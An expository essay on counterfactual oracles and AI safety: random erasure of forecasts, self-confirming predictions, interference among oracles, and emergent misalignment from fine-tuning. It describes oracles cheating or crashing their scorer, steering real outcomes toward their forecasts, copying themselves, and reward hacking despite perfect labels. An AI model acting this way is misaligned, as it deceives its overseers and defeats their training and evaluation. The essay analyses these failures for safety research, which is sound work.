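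Readers who know the formula might try to correct the forecast themselves. Multiplying 6 by 1.3 gives 7.8, which is right as long as everyone else still sees 6. But if they publish 7.8 instead, the company earns 8.88. If they then publish 8.88, it earns about 9.53, and further published corrections approach 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that erasure was meant to avoid.

The error doesn't matter to an investor who only wants to know which company will earn most, because all 26 profits grow by the same proportion. The ranking could change if readers influenced some companies more than others. A company that follows the formula and would earn 10 if its forecast went unread ends up earning 13 when the forecast is read, overtaking a company that earns 12 either way.

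#### Armstrong's simplified oracle designs

Armstrong later compared several oracles in a simpler simulation. At each step the oracle outputs a number x between −5 and 5 and then observes a random outcome whose average depends on x:

- 2x + 2, if x is at most −1
- x + 1, if x is between −1 and 1
- −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3, if x is at least 1

The average outcome equals the forecast x at x = −2 and x = 4, so these are the two fixed points. The standard deviation of the noise also depends on x. It is 0 below −2.5, 1 from −2.5 to 1, and x above 1. Armstrong added one exception, a tiny region around 2.5 where the oracle gets a perfect score by cheating, for example by tricking the person who records the outcome.

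He first tested a "deluded" oracle, which ignores its own influence. It starts at a random number, then outputs the average of all the outcomes it has seen. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, each 10,000 steps long, it settled at 4, where the noise gives it an average squared error of 16. In the other 30.7% it drifted down to the limit of −5, with an error of 9. The runs split this way because about 30% of the possible starting points lie below −2, where each outcome is on average lower than the forecast. The oracle's error was lower while it was still learning than after it had settled.

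Two further oracles took their influence into account by trying every allowed answer and then repeating the one with the lowest average error. The "low bandwidth" version could output only the 11 whole numbers, and it settled at −2 or −3 about equally often. The "high bandwidth" version could output numbers in steps of 0.1. It found the cheat at 2.5 and gave that answer every time from then on.

The counterfactual oracle used the same averaging rule as the deluded one but included only outcomes that followed an erasure, which had a probability of 1 in 10. Erasure replaced the published number with 0, so these outcomes averaged 1, and the oracle's answer soon approached 1. Outputting 2.5 had no advantage, because that cheat works only if people read the number. When people read a forecast of 1, the formula gives an average outcome of 2, and the average squared error, including noise, is also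 2. The error is calculated from Armstrong's formulas, and the other figures in the table come from his account.

| Oracle | Outcomes it learns from | Final answer | Average squared error when the answer gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | All | 4 or −5 | 16 or 9 |
| Low bandwidth | All | −2 or −3 | 1 |
| High bandwidth | All | 2.5 | 0, by cheating |
| Counterfactual | Only those after erasure | 1 | 2 |

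The deluded and counterfactual oracles differ only in which outcomes they average. Here erasure makes the forecasts far more accurate, even in read episodes, whereas among the 26 companies erasure raised the error from 0 to 19.1. The effect on accuracy depends on how people react to the forecasts, which cannot be learned from the scored episodes.

The designers can still estimate the average reaction, because the coin flip also makes the procedure a randomised experiment. If they record outcomes in read episodes, without training on them, they can compare the average with that in scored episodes. In the company example, they would find collapse rates of 18.5% in read episodes and 10% in scored ones. Since chance alone decides which episodes are read, the difference of 8.5 percentage points is the average effect of reading the forecast. This doesn't give the effect for any particular company,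 and publishing corrected forecasts would restart the feedback loop.

### Whether people want the unread forecast

Some researchers object to having the oracle predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that this assumption is plainly false once people have read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". He wants the oracle to predict what will happen after people have read its answer, and he regards their reaction as the purpose of asking.

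That question can have several correct answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the reply. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove correct if announced, though 80% is unstable. The oracle's choice among them affects the company's chances, but the question gives no basis for choosing. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. Under a mild assumption about how people react, this set is the interval between the probability when people get no information and the self-confirming value that repeated correction would reach. In the startup example, the interval is roughly 10% to 67%.

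Such an interval is more informative than either number alone. But Heitzig assumes that the oracle can estimate what would happen after every possible answer. Random erasure provides labels only for the lower end of the interval, so an oracle would have to learn the rest from cases where people read its answers, without the protection of erasure.

Armstrong defended the unread forecast as easier to interpret. It states what would have happened if nobody had seen it, so its definition doesn't depend on its own effects. People who don't understand the world very well have no idea what a self-confirming prediction might be. For some decisions, people also need to know what would happen if the forecast went unread. A regulator considering whether to rescue a company wants to know how likely it is to fail if nobody reacts. An investor who wants to know next week's share price after everyone has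 seen the forecast needs a different answer, and Heitzig's objection holds for her.

The gap matters much less in Christiano's original use of random selection. The system in *Human in counterfactual loop* predicts an overseer's judgement, which is what its users want. Christiano argued that with a strong predictor, any failure comes from either a wrong prediction or a mistake that a human overseer would also have made. An oracle that forecasts share prices or bankruptcies can also be wrong because its readers' reactions change the outcome.

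The unread outcome can also be odd enough to change how people behave. *Humans get different counterfactuals* considers designs that depend on what would happen if a very unlikely event occurred, such as an AI failing to turn on. People might conclude from such an event that all their models are wrong and start behaving wildly, or they might be embarrassed by the failure and turn the AI on anyway.

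Both reactions could affect an oracle. If investors receive a forecast every week and one week it is missing, some may take that as bad news and sell. The label then records what happens when an expected forecast is missing, and the oracle learns to predict that. A higher scoring probability would make missing forecasts routine and less alarming. But staff could still ask the question again and read the second answer, and then a forecast from the same oracle would have influenced the label.

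## Keeping the label independent of the answer

Asking again after an erasure is only one way for the oracle's influence to reach the label while the scored answer stays hidden. The condition that Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on is

𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E)

for every answer o. In a scored episode, in other words, the expected outcome is the same whatever the oracle has answered.

This equation is about cause and effect, not correlation. An oracle that has read the accounts might forecast a 60% chance of collapse for a troubled company and 2% for a healthy one. Troubled companies collapse more often, so high forecasts and collapses will go together even if nobody reads the forecasts. The right test keeps the question and the state of the world fixed and changes only the answer. If F(o) is the outcome that the scorer would record in a scored episode had the oracle answered o, then the label is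 independent of the answer if F(o) and F(o′) have the same distribution for every pair of answers o and o′.

### What independence requires

The answer must be kept from machines as well as people until scoring, because a trading program that acts on the forecast moves the share price just as an investor would, even if no person sees the forecast. People may see the question. News that somebody has asked about a company could unsettle investors, but the effect would be the same whatever the oracle had answered. Both this news and the absence of a forecast people expected can change the label without making it depend on the answer.

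The outcome has to come from a simple automatic process. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the scorer takes it from a source chosen in advance. Suppose a clerk who could see the forecast recorded the outcome. If a company had sold most of its business to pay its creditors, the clerk might record either a collapse or a survival, and may be more inclined to record a collapse after seeing a forecast of 90%. The label would then depend on the answer, even if no investor had seen the forecast and the model never tried to alter the record.

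Some questions have no outcome unless people act. If users ask whether a medical treatment will work, the oracle's answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, describes a similar arrangement for choosing a research team to fund. If nobody sees the answer, the funders pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare them. They commit to this beforehand, so the hidden answer doesn't affect which teams get a trial.

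Finally, no substitute for the answer may reach the world before the scorer records the outcome. Ordinary users are most likely to break this requirement, often without noticing.

### Asking again after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid users to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Call the two systems the main oracle and the backup, and write E₁ and E₂ for their erasures. Users want to know 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome if they read neither answer. But the main oracle's score depends only on its own erasure, so its best answer is

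𝔼(F | E₁) = p · 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂) + (1 − p) · 𝔼(F | E₁, not E₂)

With p at 1%, the last term has 99% of the weight, and it describes a world where people have read the backup's forecast.

Someone who knew this rule asked online what could go wrong if users broke it. Suppose a person will succeed unless an oracle predicts failure. A backup oracle is scored only when both oracles' answers stay hidden, so it predicts success. The person reads that prediction and succeeds, so the main oracle's label is success in every case. The reasoning is correct for this example, but it requires that the backup have clean labels of its own and that reading its forecast not change the outcome.

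In the company example, the backup forecasts 10%, which raises the chance of collapse to 18.5% once investors read it. The main oracle's best answer is then 0.01 · 10% + 0.99 · 18.5%, or about 18.4%. If staff have several backups and turn to the next one after each erasure, the main oracle's best answer is 25.6% with two backups and about 53% with nine. It keeps rising towards the self-confirming prediction of 67% as they add more.

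Staff would more likely ask the same oracle again, which is worse. Suppose they ask once more after every erasure, and the model gives the same answer o both times because it can't tell the repeat from the first attempt. After an erased first attempt, people then nearly always read o on the second. Over all scored episodes, the expected label is about 0.10 + 0.83 · o, and a supervised learner settles where this equals o, at about 60%. A reward-based learner would again do best by forecasting 100%. In the online questioner's example, if the model started out predicting failure, 99% of the labels from first attempts would confirm it.

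Rephrasing the question has the same effect. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats this as likely in practice, because operators want answers to all their questions, and it adds that answers to different questions can be logically connected. If erasure hides the forecast of collapse but investors read the oracle's forecast of the company's bond price, they can work out roughly what the hidden forecast was. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure:

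R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m))

They present this as a way to ask more questions at once, but it also hides related forecasts together. Someone still has to decide which questions are related.

The simplest fix is to follow the rule. One of Armstrong's sample entries in *Contest* is a request for Google's share price a month ahead. If the programmers don't see the answer, they must not ask this oracle or any other for a month. At p = 1%, users who ask once a month would miss a forecast about once in eight years. The average loss is small, but it could happen in the month when they need the forecast most. A participant in the discussion suggested "erasure insurance" to compensate them. If a missing forecast costs a firm $1 million, the fair premium is $10,000 per question.

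A backup also adds little that a smaller p would not, as the online questioner noticed. Two oracles with p at 1% leave users without an answer once in 10,000 questions. A single oracle with p at 0.01% does so equally often and has clean labels, though a hundred times fewer of them.

Another suggestion was to have the oracle assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one, so that repeated questions would do no harm. Armstrong objected that if Alice asks N times, the oracle must then predict a world where all N answers disappear. Such a world has a probability of only p^N, and Alice would probably be very frustrated in it, so her behaviour in that state would determine every forecast.

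One entry in *Contest* deliberately makes the label depend on the oracle. After an erasure, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on subquestions, and a program measures the distance between the person's answer and the hidden one. Dai asked whether the oracle might answer the subquestions in a way that made the main answer easier to predict. Another participant described an extreme case in which the oracle answers every question with an argument that persuades the reader to return the same argument, which then matches the hidden answer perfectly. Scoring the main answer only when all the sub-answers are also erased would remove this incentive. But with three subquestions at p = 1%, only one in a million erasures of the main answer would count, and the person would have to answer all the subquestions unaided.

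### Several oracles with separate coins

Even if a bank never repeats a question, a rival bank may have its own oracle. A commenter on Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that each oracle would then train while the others' forecasts were public, and that the oracles could eventually learn to make manipulative predictions unless the groups coordinated their random numbers. A reader vaguely agreed but asked for a specific example.

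Suppose ten banks each have an oracle that forecasts whether the company will collapse, and each bank independently triggers erasure with probability p = 1%. When erasure hides one forecast, the chance that it also hides the other nine is 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸. Almost every label therefore comes from a week in which investors have read other banks' forecasts. Suppose also that investors react to the average published forecast as they reacted to the single one before. If all ten oracles start by forecasting 10%, the labels will have a collapse rate of 18.5%. The oracles then learn to forecast 18.5%, which raises the rate to 25.7%, and this continues until they all forecast about 67%.

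Each oracle still meets Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition, because its hidden answer has no effect on its own label. None could improve its score by forecasting 100%. They reach the self-confirming prediction because each accurately predicts a world the others have influenced. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives a similar example with two counterfactual oracles, one at OpenAI and one at DeepMind, that both forecast semiconductor prices. As each adjusts to the other, the two in effect search for a fixed point, because only fixed points are stable pairs of answers.

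In the discussion under *Contest*, one participant accepted that normal training converges to a fixed point but asked why that was bad. They were worried about powerful optimisation working against people. Ten oracles that drift to 67% are less alarming than one that steers towards 100%, but the company's chance of collapse has still risen from 10% to 67%.

Statisticians call this problem interference. Randomised experiments usually assume that each person's response depends only on that person's own treatment. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) studies social networks, where this assumption fails because people's reactions to a new service depend on whether their friends have it. In the paper's notation, z is the full list of who receives the treatment, and Y_i(z) is person i's response, which may depend on the whole list. For the ten banks, z would list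 which forecasts erasure hides. The banks want labels from weeks in which all ten forecasts are hidden, but separate coins nearly always produce weeks in which only one is.

Ugander and colleagues use one condition called full neighbourhood exposure, which holds for a person if they and all their neighbours in the network receive the same treatment. *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) explains that when a separate coin flip decides each person's treatment, the probability of full exposure shrinks exponentially with the number of neighbours, as it does for the ten banks. Both papers address this by dividing the network into clusters and assigning each cluster as a whole.

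For the banks, the equivalent is a single shared coin that hides all ten forecasts or none. The probability that the other nine are hidden when one is therefore rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1, and the best answer returns to 10%. The banks could use a public lottery draw, held after they have all locked away their answers. However, no bank then has a forecast in a scored week. Each has a reason to cheat, because a bank that publishes anyway has the only forecast on the market. If investors react to that forecast as strongly as they did to the average of ten, one cheating bank is enough to defeat the arrangement. If they react only a tenth as strongly, the other nine oracles settle at about 12%.

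Clusters help less when they affect one another. Suppose the oracles for carmakers, chipmakers, steelmakers and lenders use a separate coin for each industry, but a carmaker's prospects depend on forecasts in all four. At p = 1%, when erasure hides the car forecasts, the chance that it also hides the other three sets is one in a million. *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* identifies the same weakness in networks, where a person with neighbours in many clusters still has a tiny exposure probability and estimates can remain extremely noisy.

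Ugander and colleagues also consider looser conditions, such as requiring only a certain fraction of a person's neighbours to have the same treatment. This can bias the estimate, but they note that some bias may be worth accepting to reduce noise. An oracle's designers could make a similar compromise by sharing a coin only with the few providers whose forecasts move markets.

### Forecasts that people have already read

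A shared coin hides only current forecasts. Investors who left because of last week's forecast don't return just because this week's is hidden. The answer in a scored episode can't affect that episode's label, but the same model produced last week's forecast, so the label still reflects the model's influence.

Suppose an oracle makes weekly forecasts for many companies like the one in the example. Only the latest published forecast influences investors, and that influence halves each week. In a scored week, the chance of collapse is then 0.10 + 0.425 · o, where o is the previous week's forecast, and the oracle's forecasts settle at about 17.4% instead of 10%. If the influence never fades, they settle at 67%, and erasure makes no difference.

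In the terms of a randomised experiment, earlier forecasts are like neighbouring subjects whose treatment is already fixed, so a new coin flip can't change it. If the oracle makes a forecast only every four weeks, the remaining influence falls to a sixteenth of what it was and the oracle settles at 10.6%, but users get a quarter as many forecasts. The designers can't save money by leaving gaps only before scored episodes, because the dates in the oracle's background data would then reveal when it was about to be scored.

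A less disruptive option is to start the silence after the erasure. Every question is then about an outcome four weeks ahead, and after an erasure, users read no forecasts until the scorer has recorded the outcome. This gives earlier influence time to fade, and users lose forecasts only when the coin flip results in erasure.

A participant in the discussion under *Contest* proposed a rule of this kind for another purpose. Under it, whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure, people stop using oracles for N days. This prevents a chain in which one oracle predicts a message that people will write with a later oracle's help, and that oracle predicts a still later message. An earlier proposal, never to use an oracle within the forecast period of another, would have required constant worldwide coordination.

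How much time these pauses take up depends on how often erasures happen. If users ask one question a day about events 30 days ahead and p is 1%, an erasure happens on average after 100 days of forecasting and is followed by a 30-day wait, so users are without forecasts about 23% of the time. If they ask ten questions a day, with a separate coin flip for each, the figure rises to about 74%. Using one flip for all the questions asked on the same day brings it back to about 23%.

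### Choosing what the scored world leaves out

These repairs also change what the oracle predicts. With separate coins, a scored week is missing one of the ten banks' forecasts, and with a shared coin it is missing all ten. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* compares several other worlds an oracle might predict.

One possible counterfactual is a world where this particular oracle doesn't exist. People there would have a reason to build another, especially if the question is important. The original oracle would then have to predict the replacement's forecast, which might depend on yet another replacement, and the chain could again end in a fixed point.

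In a world where nobody can build any oracle, this chain never starts. But that world may be too different from ours for some predictions to be useful, and no coin flip can produce it, so there are no labels to train on. It is also unclear what that world would have to exclude, because existing prediction software can make self-confirming forecasts, and so can people without any machine, as in an asset bubble.

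A commenter suggested a world where oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. That world is closer to ours, and people there would gain nothing by building a second oracle.

The essay concludes that avoiding fixed points among several oracles requires them to predict a world where oracles are impossible, and that nobody knows how to train them to do this. This seems too pessimistic for short forecasts. If a shared coin flip decides when people stop reading all participating oracles' forecasts for a while, the scorer can take labels from a real period in which nobody reads them. This comes close to the commenter's proposal, although people in that period know that the forecasts will return and may act on that knowledge.

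The essay also suggests replacing the oracle with a simpler one that gives a fixed set of probabilities. In the company example, suppose that after each erasure investors read a standard forecast of 10% and react to it as they would to the oracle's own. The collapse rate in the labels is then 18.5%, so the oracle learns to forecast that. When investors read its forecast, the true chance of collapse is 25.7%, so the forecast is about 7 percentage points too low, compared with 8.5 under ordinary erasure. Erasure in Armstrong's simplified simulation worked this way, replacing the published number with 0.

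A replacement also avoids an unexplained gap, so staff have less reason to ask again. But the replacement largely determines the result. If it were a standard forecast of 50%, the collapse rate in the labels would be 52.5%. The designers therefore have to choose the replacement themselves and keep the oracle from influencing the choice.

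## What the trained model may be aiming at

If the designers close every route by which a hidden answer could reach the label, the training loss does not reward manipulation. The trained oracle may still manipulate people, depending on which goal, if any, it acquired in training.

Dai at first drew this conclusion. He wrote in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that, with a secure automatic scorer, "reward hacking and self-confirming predictions can't happen". He discussed the claim in the comments with Christiano and Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, and later added the note that he had changed his mind.

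### The exchange with Turner and Christiano

Turner thought Dai was assuming too much. The scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so the oracle can in principle affect it. The score is whatever that machine produces, which may differ from what the designers intended. For example, an answer might contain characters that crash the scoring program and leave a loss of 0 in its memory. Turner compared attempts to make the scorer harder to hack to "boxing", or confining a dangerous AI to a restricted computer. He argued that in both cases the designers are still running a system that is "looking for ways to hurt you".

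Dai asked how big this risk was. With these precautions, tampering seemed much less likely to him than under reinforcement learning or when people produce the label after seeing the answer. The risk also depends on the format of the answer. An oracle that can only return a whole percentage has 101 possible answers, so its designers can test the scorer on all of them. They cannot do this for an oracle that writes pages of text. Even a short answer doesn't rule out tampering by the computation that produces it, since that computation also runs on physical hardware.

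Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, would not optimise for hacking the scorer. For a supervised learner, this follows from the gradient −2 · (F − o) · ∇_θ o, which has no term for the answer's effect on the scorer. If an answer happens to corrupt the score, the gradient doesn't account for the resulting drop in loss, so training doesn't make such answers more common.

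He conceded that an oracle that gives itself zero loss by hacking the scorer will receive no further updates, because when the recorded label equals the answer, F − o is 0 and the gradient vanishes. Gradient descent doesn't push a model towards tampering, but it also doesn't correct a model that already tampers successfully. Christiano pointed out that the same is true of a model that interferes with its training in some other way or copies itself to another machine.

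Developers can also weaken this protection by how they choose between models. Suppose they train 20 versions of the company oracle and keep the one with the lowest recorded loss. If 19 forecast honestly and have an average loss of 0.09, while one tampers with the scorer and has a loss of 0, the developers will keep the one that tampers. Christiano's argument doesn't cover this step, because the developers choose by comparing losses and don't use a gradient.

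### Several goals fit the same training data

Christiano wanted to study Turner's worry as a problem of inner alignment, a term from work on trained models that themselves search for outputs that serve some goal. Training selects a model by its loss, but the model may select its outputs by a different criterion. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two criteria match.

Dai then worked out which goals an oracle might acquire. He first contrasted a model that minimises the true distance between its answer and the label with one that minimises the number the scorer computes. Only the second would hack the scorer if it could, because a false score leaves the true distance unchanged. As long as neither can tamper with the scorer, both give the same answers and have the same loss, so developers would need another technique, such as examining the models' internals, to tell them apart.

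He soon saw that even the first goal is unsafe, because a model can also reduce the true distance by moving the label towards its answer. How it would do this depends on what it takes the label to be. If the label is the company's fate, the model would have to make the company collapse or survive, and if it is a database entry, the model would have to edit the entry. People want an oracle that minimises the distance while treating the label as beyond its influence, even if the oracle could influence the label.

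In the company example, all four goals in the table lead to a forecast of 10% when tampering is impossible.

| What the model minimises | If it can falsify the score | If it can influence the label |
|---|---|---|
| The loss the scorer computes | Falsifies it | Influences the label if that is easier |
| The true distance between its answer and the recorded outcome | Leaves the score alone | Edits the record to match its answer |
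| The true distance between its answer and the event itself | Leaves the score alone | Makes the event match its answer |
| The true distance, treating the label as beyond its influence | Leaves the score alone | Forecasts 10% and leaves the label alone |

Dai called the agent in the last row "rather unnatural" and wondered whether training could be made to produce one. Such an agent is unnatural if it makes plans, because it then has to ignore some of its own options. A weather model turns pressure readings into a chance of rain without planning, so it has no options to ignore. Dai's worry therefore depends on whether training an oracle produces something that plans. An oracle that forecasts the behaviour of banks and governments needs some way to represent other people's plans, but that doesn't imply it has plans of its own.

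Good security helps even if the oracle has one of the bad goals. Suppose a model aims for the smallest true distance and could try to force the company's collapse during a scored episode. It would then forecast 100%, for a loss of 0 if the attempt succeeds and an expected loss of 0.90 if it fails. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected loss of 0.09, so the attempt lowers the model's expected loss only if its chance of success is above 90%. Below that, the model forecasts 10%, just as a harmless model would. This protects people while the defences hold, but it also makes a long record of honest forecasts weak evidence of a harmless goal. The calculation changes if the model can attack the scorer without altering its forecast, since a failed attempt may then add nothing to its loss.

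Another commenter suggested that an oracle that minimises only its current loss might arrange for many copies of itself to run under conditions that guarantee a perfect score. Since it couldn't tell which copy it was, running many such copies would raise the chance that it was one of them. Christiano replied that training would penalise this behaviour if it appeared in the training episodes, so this too was an inner alignment problem.

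### A theorem about feedback on behaviour

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, address the same difficulty in training a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe. They prove that if training uses feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour, it can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training may instead produce a system that predicts how the evaluation will turn out.

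One example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. While the station's wind gauge works, a system that aims to be right about the weather gives the same answers as one that has learned to match the station's report. If the gauge jams after training and always shows "no wind", the first system will ignore it and estimate the wind from the other measurements, while the second will answer "no wind".

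The company oracle could face the same situation. Suppose its scorer looks up each company in an official register that contained no errors during training. A model that forecasts bankruptcies and a model that forecasts entries in the register would then get the same scores in training. If the register later starts listing healthy companies as bankrupt, only the first model still forecasts what people want to know. If the oracle never stops learning, even the first model could come to forecast the register, because each false entry in a scored episode would train it to do so.

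Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems that are not agents, so building an oracle without long-term goals is not enough to guarantee honesty. But the theorem rules out only that guarantee, and does not imply that a dishonest system is likely. They also show that, under certain circumstances, correct feedback gives a system an incentive to answer honestly. The theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, so developers who can inspect a model's internal workings may be able to do better.

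Developers can also try to create training situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies this approach in reinforcement learning. Developers using its method don't need to know the wrong goal in advance, but they must be able to train in the distinguishing situations once they find them, and the reward there must reliably favour the right goal. For an oracle, developers might build a decoy scorer with an obvious weakness, while a second, protected scorer computes the training loss. A model that attacked the decoy would receive a high loss if its forecast was bad. However, a capable model might learn to recognise decoys. The approach also assumes that the protected scorer is secure, which Turner questioned.

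### Influence across episodes

An oracle might also use today's answer to make later questions easier. A commenter named Ofer described a learning algorithm that would encourage this. After each episode, it randomises all the parameters of a model that failed and leaves a successful model unchanged. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 episodes, whereas a model that uses its early answers to guarantee later successes can survive indefinitely. After a long run, the surviving model therefore probably influences later episodes, even though the algorithm only ever evaluates one episode at a time. Each step of gradient descent, by contrast, moves the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the loss in the current episode, and so away from sacrificing accuracy now for an easier question later. Ofer agreed that his argument did not apply to gradient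 descent, though he thought it might apply to evolutionary algorithms, which copy successful models and discard the others. Christiano added that most learning algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising performance within each episode. The coin flip also discourages manipulation, because the oracle can't predict when a manipulative forecast will go unread and be scored against what happens without it. However, a manipulation that doesn't reduce accuracy produces no loss for training to reduce, and another commenter warned that models that optimise for later episodes may be simpler or easier for training to find.

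### Safe approximation

Dai listed a separate problem, which he called "safe approximation". An oracle often won't be able to predict something exactly, and its best attempt might be dangerous even if the oracle has no bad goal. His example was an oracle that can't predict a person's behaviour exactly and so ends up predicting "a human-like agent with non-human values".

When an oracle forecasts a single number, the loss usually gives a fair idea of how much harm its errors do. A forecast of 12% instead of 10% adds 0.0004 to the expected penalty, and few investors would act differently because of it. The loss is less informative when the oracle predicts a person's decisions, as in Christiano's original proposal. Suppose a bank's system predicts whether an overseer would approve each payment, and two models each get 1% of cases wrong. One holds up harmless payments, while the other approves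 fraudulent ones that the overseer would have stopped. If the loss counts only the share of wrong predictions, both models score 0.01, but the second could ruin the bank.

The designers could penalize a wrong approval more than a wrong delay, which would help with mistakes they can foresee. Random selection also means that both kinds of mistake can be scored. Neither measure removes Dai's problem, because a rare and disastrous mistake adds little to the average loss until it has happened. A model with slightly wrong values might match the overseer on a million ordinary payments and differ on one that matters enormously.

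### Evidence from fine-tuning language models

Recent experiments test whether a low loss on a narrow task limits what a model learns from that task. Most fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In the standard supervised method, the loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the text in the examples.

The best-known result is from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on thousands of programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give answers on unrelated subjects that expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and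 colleagues had selected for interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers from any of the fields produced broad misbehaviour, while training on correct answers did not. For instance, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

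These results show that the training examples do not by themselves determine how broadly a model will generalise from them. The results are weaker evidence about goals, because a model can write about taking over the world without pursuing a plan to do it. The models were also trained directly on examples of bad behaviour, whereas an oracle's labels record what happened.

#### How common the effect is

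Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 models with public parameters. They trained two copies of each public model, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared the copies on 240 unfinished sentences. They did this with two random seeds. GPT-4o again showed the effect, but only two of the 12 public models showed it with both seeds. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, so the effect may become more common as models grow.

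The effect also appeared late in training. One large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions had measurably worsened. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that broad misbehaviour mostly increased as the training loss fell. The researchers fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, and no schedule gave clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower loss. The two studies are compatible if the loss keeps falling after the model has nearly mastered the task.

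A counterfactual oracle has to keep learning, so smaller training steps are a better remedy than stopping early. In the GPT-4o experiment, Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of its original value, which removed about three quarters of the misbehaviour while keeping 98% of the task performance. However, an oracle trained this way would adapt more slowly to a recession.

#### The same answers can teach different lessons

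Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code, but rewrote the requests to say the code was for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, although the training answers were nearly identical.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the point with a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct solutions to maths problems, all written in Spanish and capital letters. The model learned both habits. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the solutions unchanged. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

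An oracle's training data could be ambiguous in the same way. The label gives the model the correct number, but the model can learn to produce that number by forecasting the event, the register or the scorer's behaviour. The background data supplied with the question may influence which of these it learns to forecast.

Training a model only on correct answers can even make it cheat more. In *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini had to solve programming problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as an exception. When instructed to pass the tests by any means, the model cheated in 28% of its solutions. The experimenters discarded those solutions and fine-tuned the model on 146 honest ones, without the instruction. The resulting model cheated more than the original on new problems of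 the same kind. When they kept the instruction in the training examples, the model cheated less than the original.

The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. Half of the training examples mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, even though the final program was honest. Turner, who had suggested the experiment, took the result as support for his view that training reinforces the computations that lead to an answer as well as the answer itself. A commenter objected that training makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of the same text, which need not strengthen the computation that originally produced it. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help settle the matter, but the experiment did not include this and covered only one kind of task.

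The result doesn't conflict with the guarantee from random selection, which covers the current model's behaviour but not what the next training step will teach it. An oracle that learns only from the distance between its numerical forecast and the outcome has no written reasoning to imitate, so it avoids the most obvious version of this problem. Designers would reintroduce it if they fine-tuned the oracle on the reasoning that accompanied its most accurate forecasts in scored episodes.

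#### What the model contained before fine-tuning

Several studies trace emergent misalignment to characters the model learned from its original training text. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that separates this activity into individual features. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

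*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar finding for a small group of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

The form of the training data also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents and found that the ones most closely connected with such features were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause broad misbehaviour, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Zhang and colleagues, however, produced broad misbehaviour by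 fine-tuning on human-written answers to chemistry questions. The answers least popular with readers had a stronger effect, but even the most popular ones had some.

This work makes Dai's example of a human-like agent with the wrong values concrete. A language model trained on bad advice seems to learn it by imitating a general type of character who would give such advice, and it picks up that character's other traits too. An oracle built on a language model would start out able to imitate the same characters, while one trained from scratch on company accounts would not, although it could still acquire any of the goals in the table.

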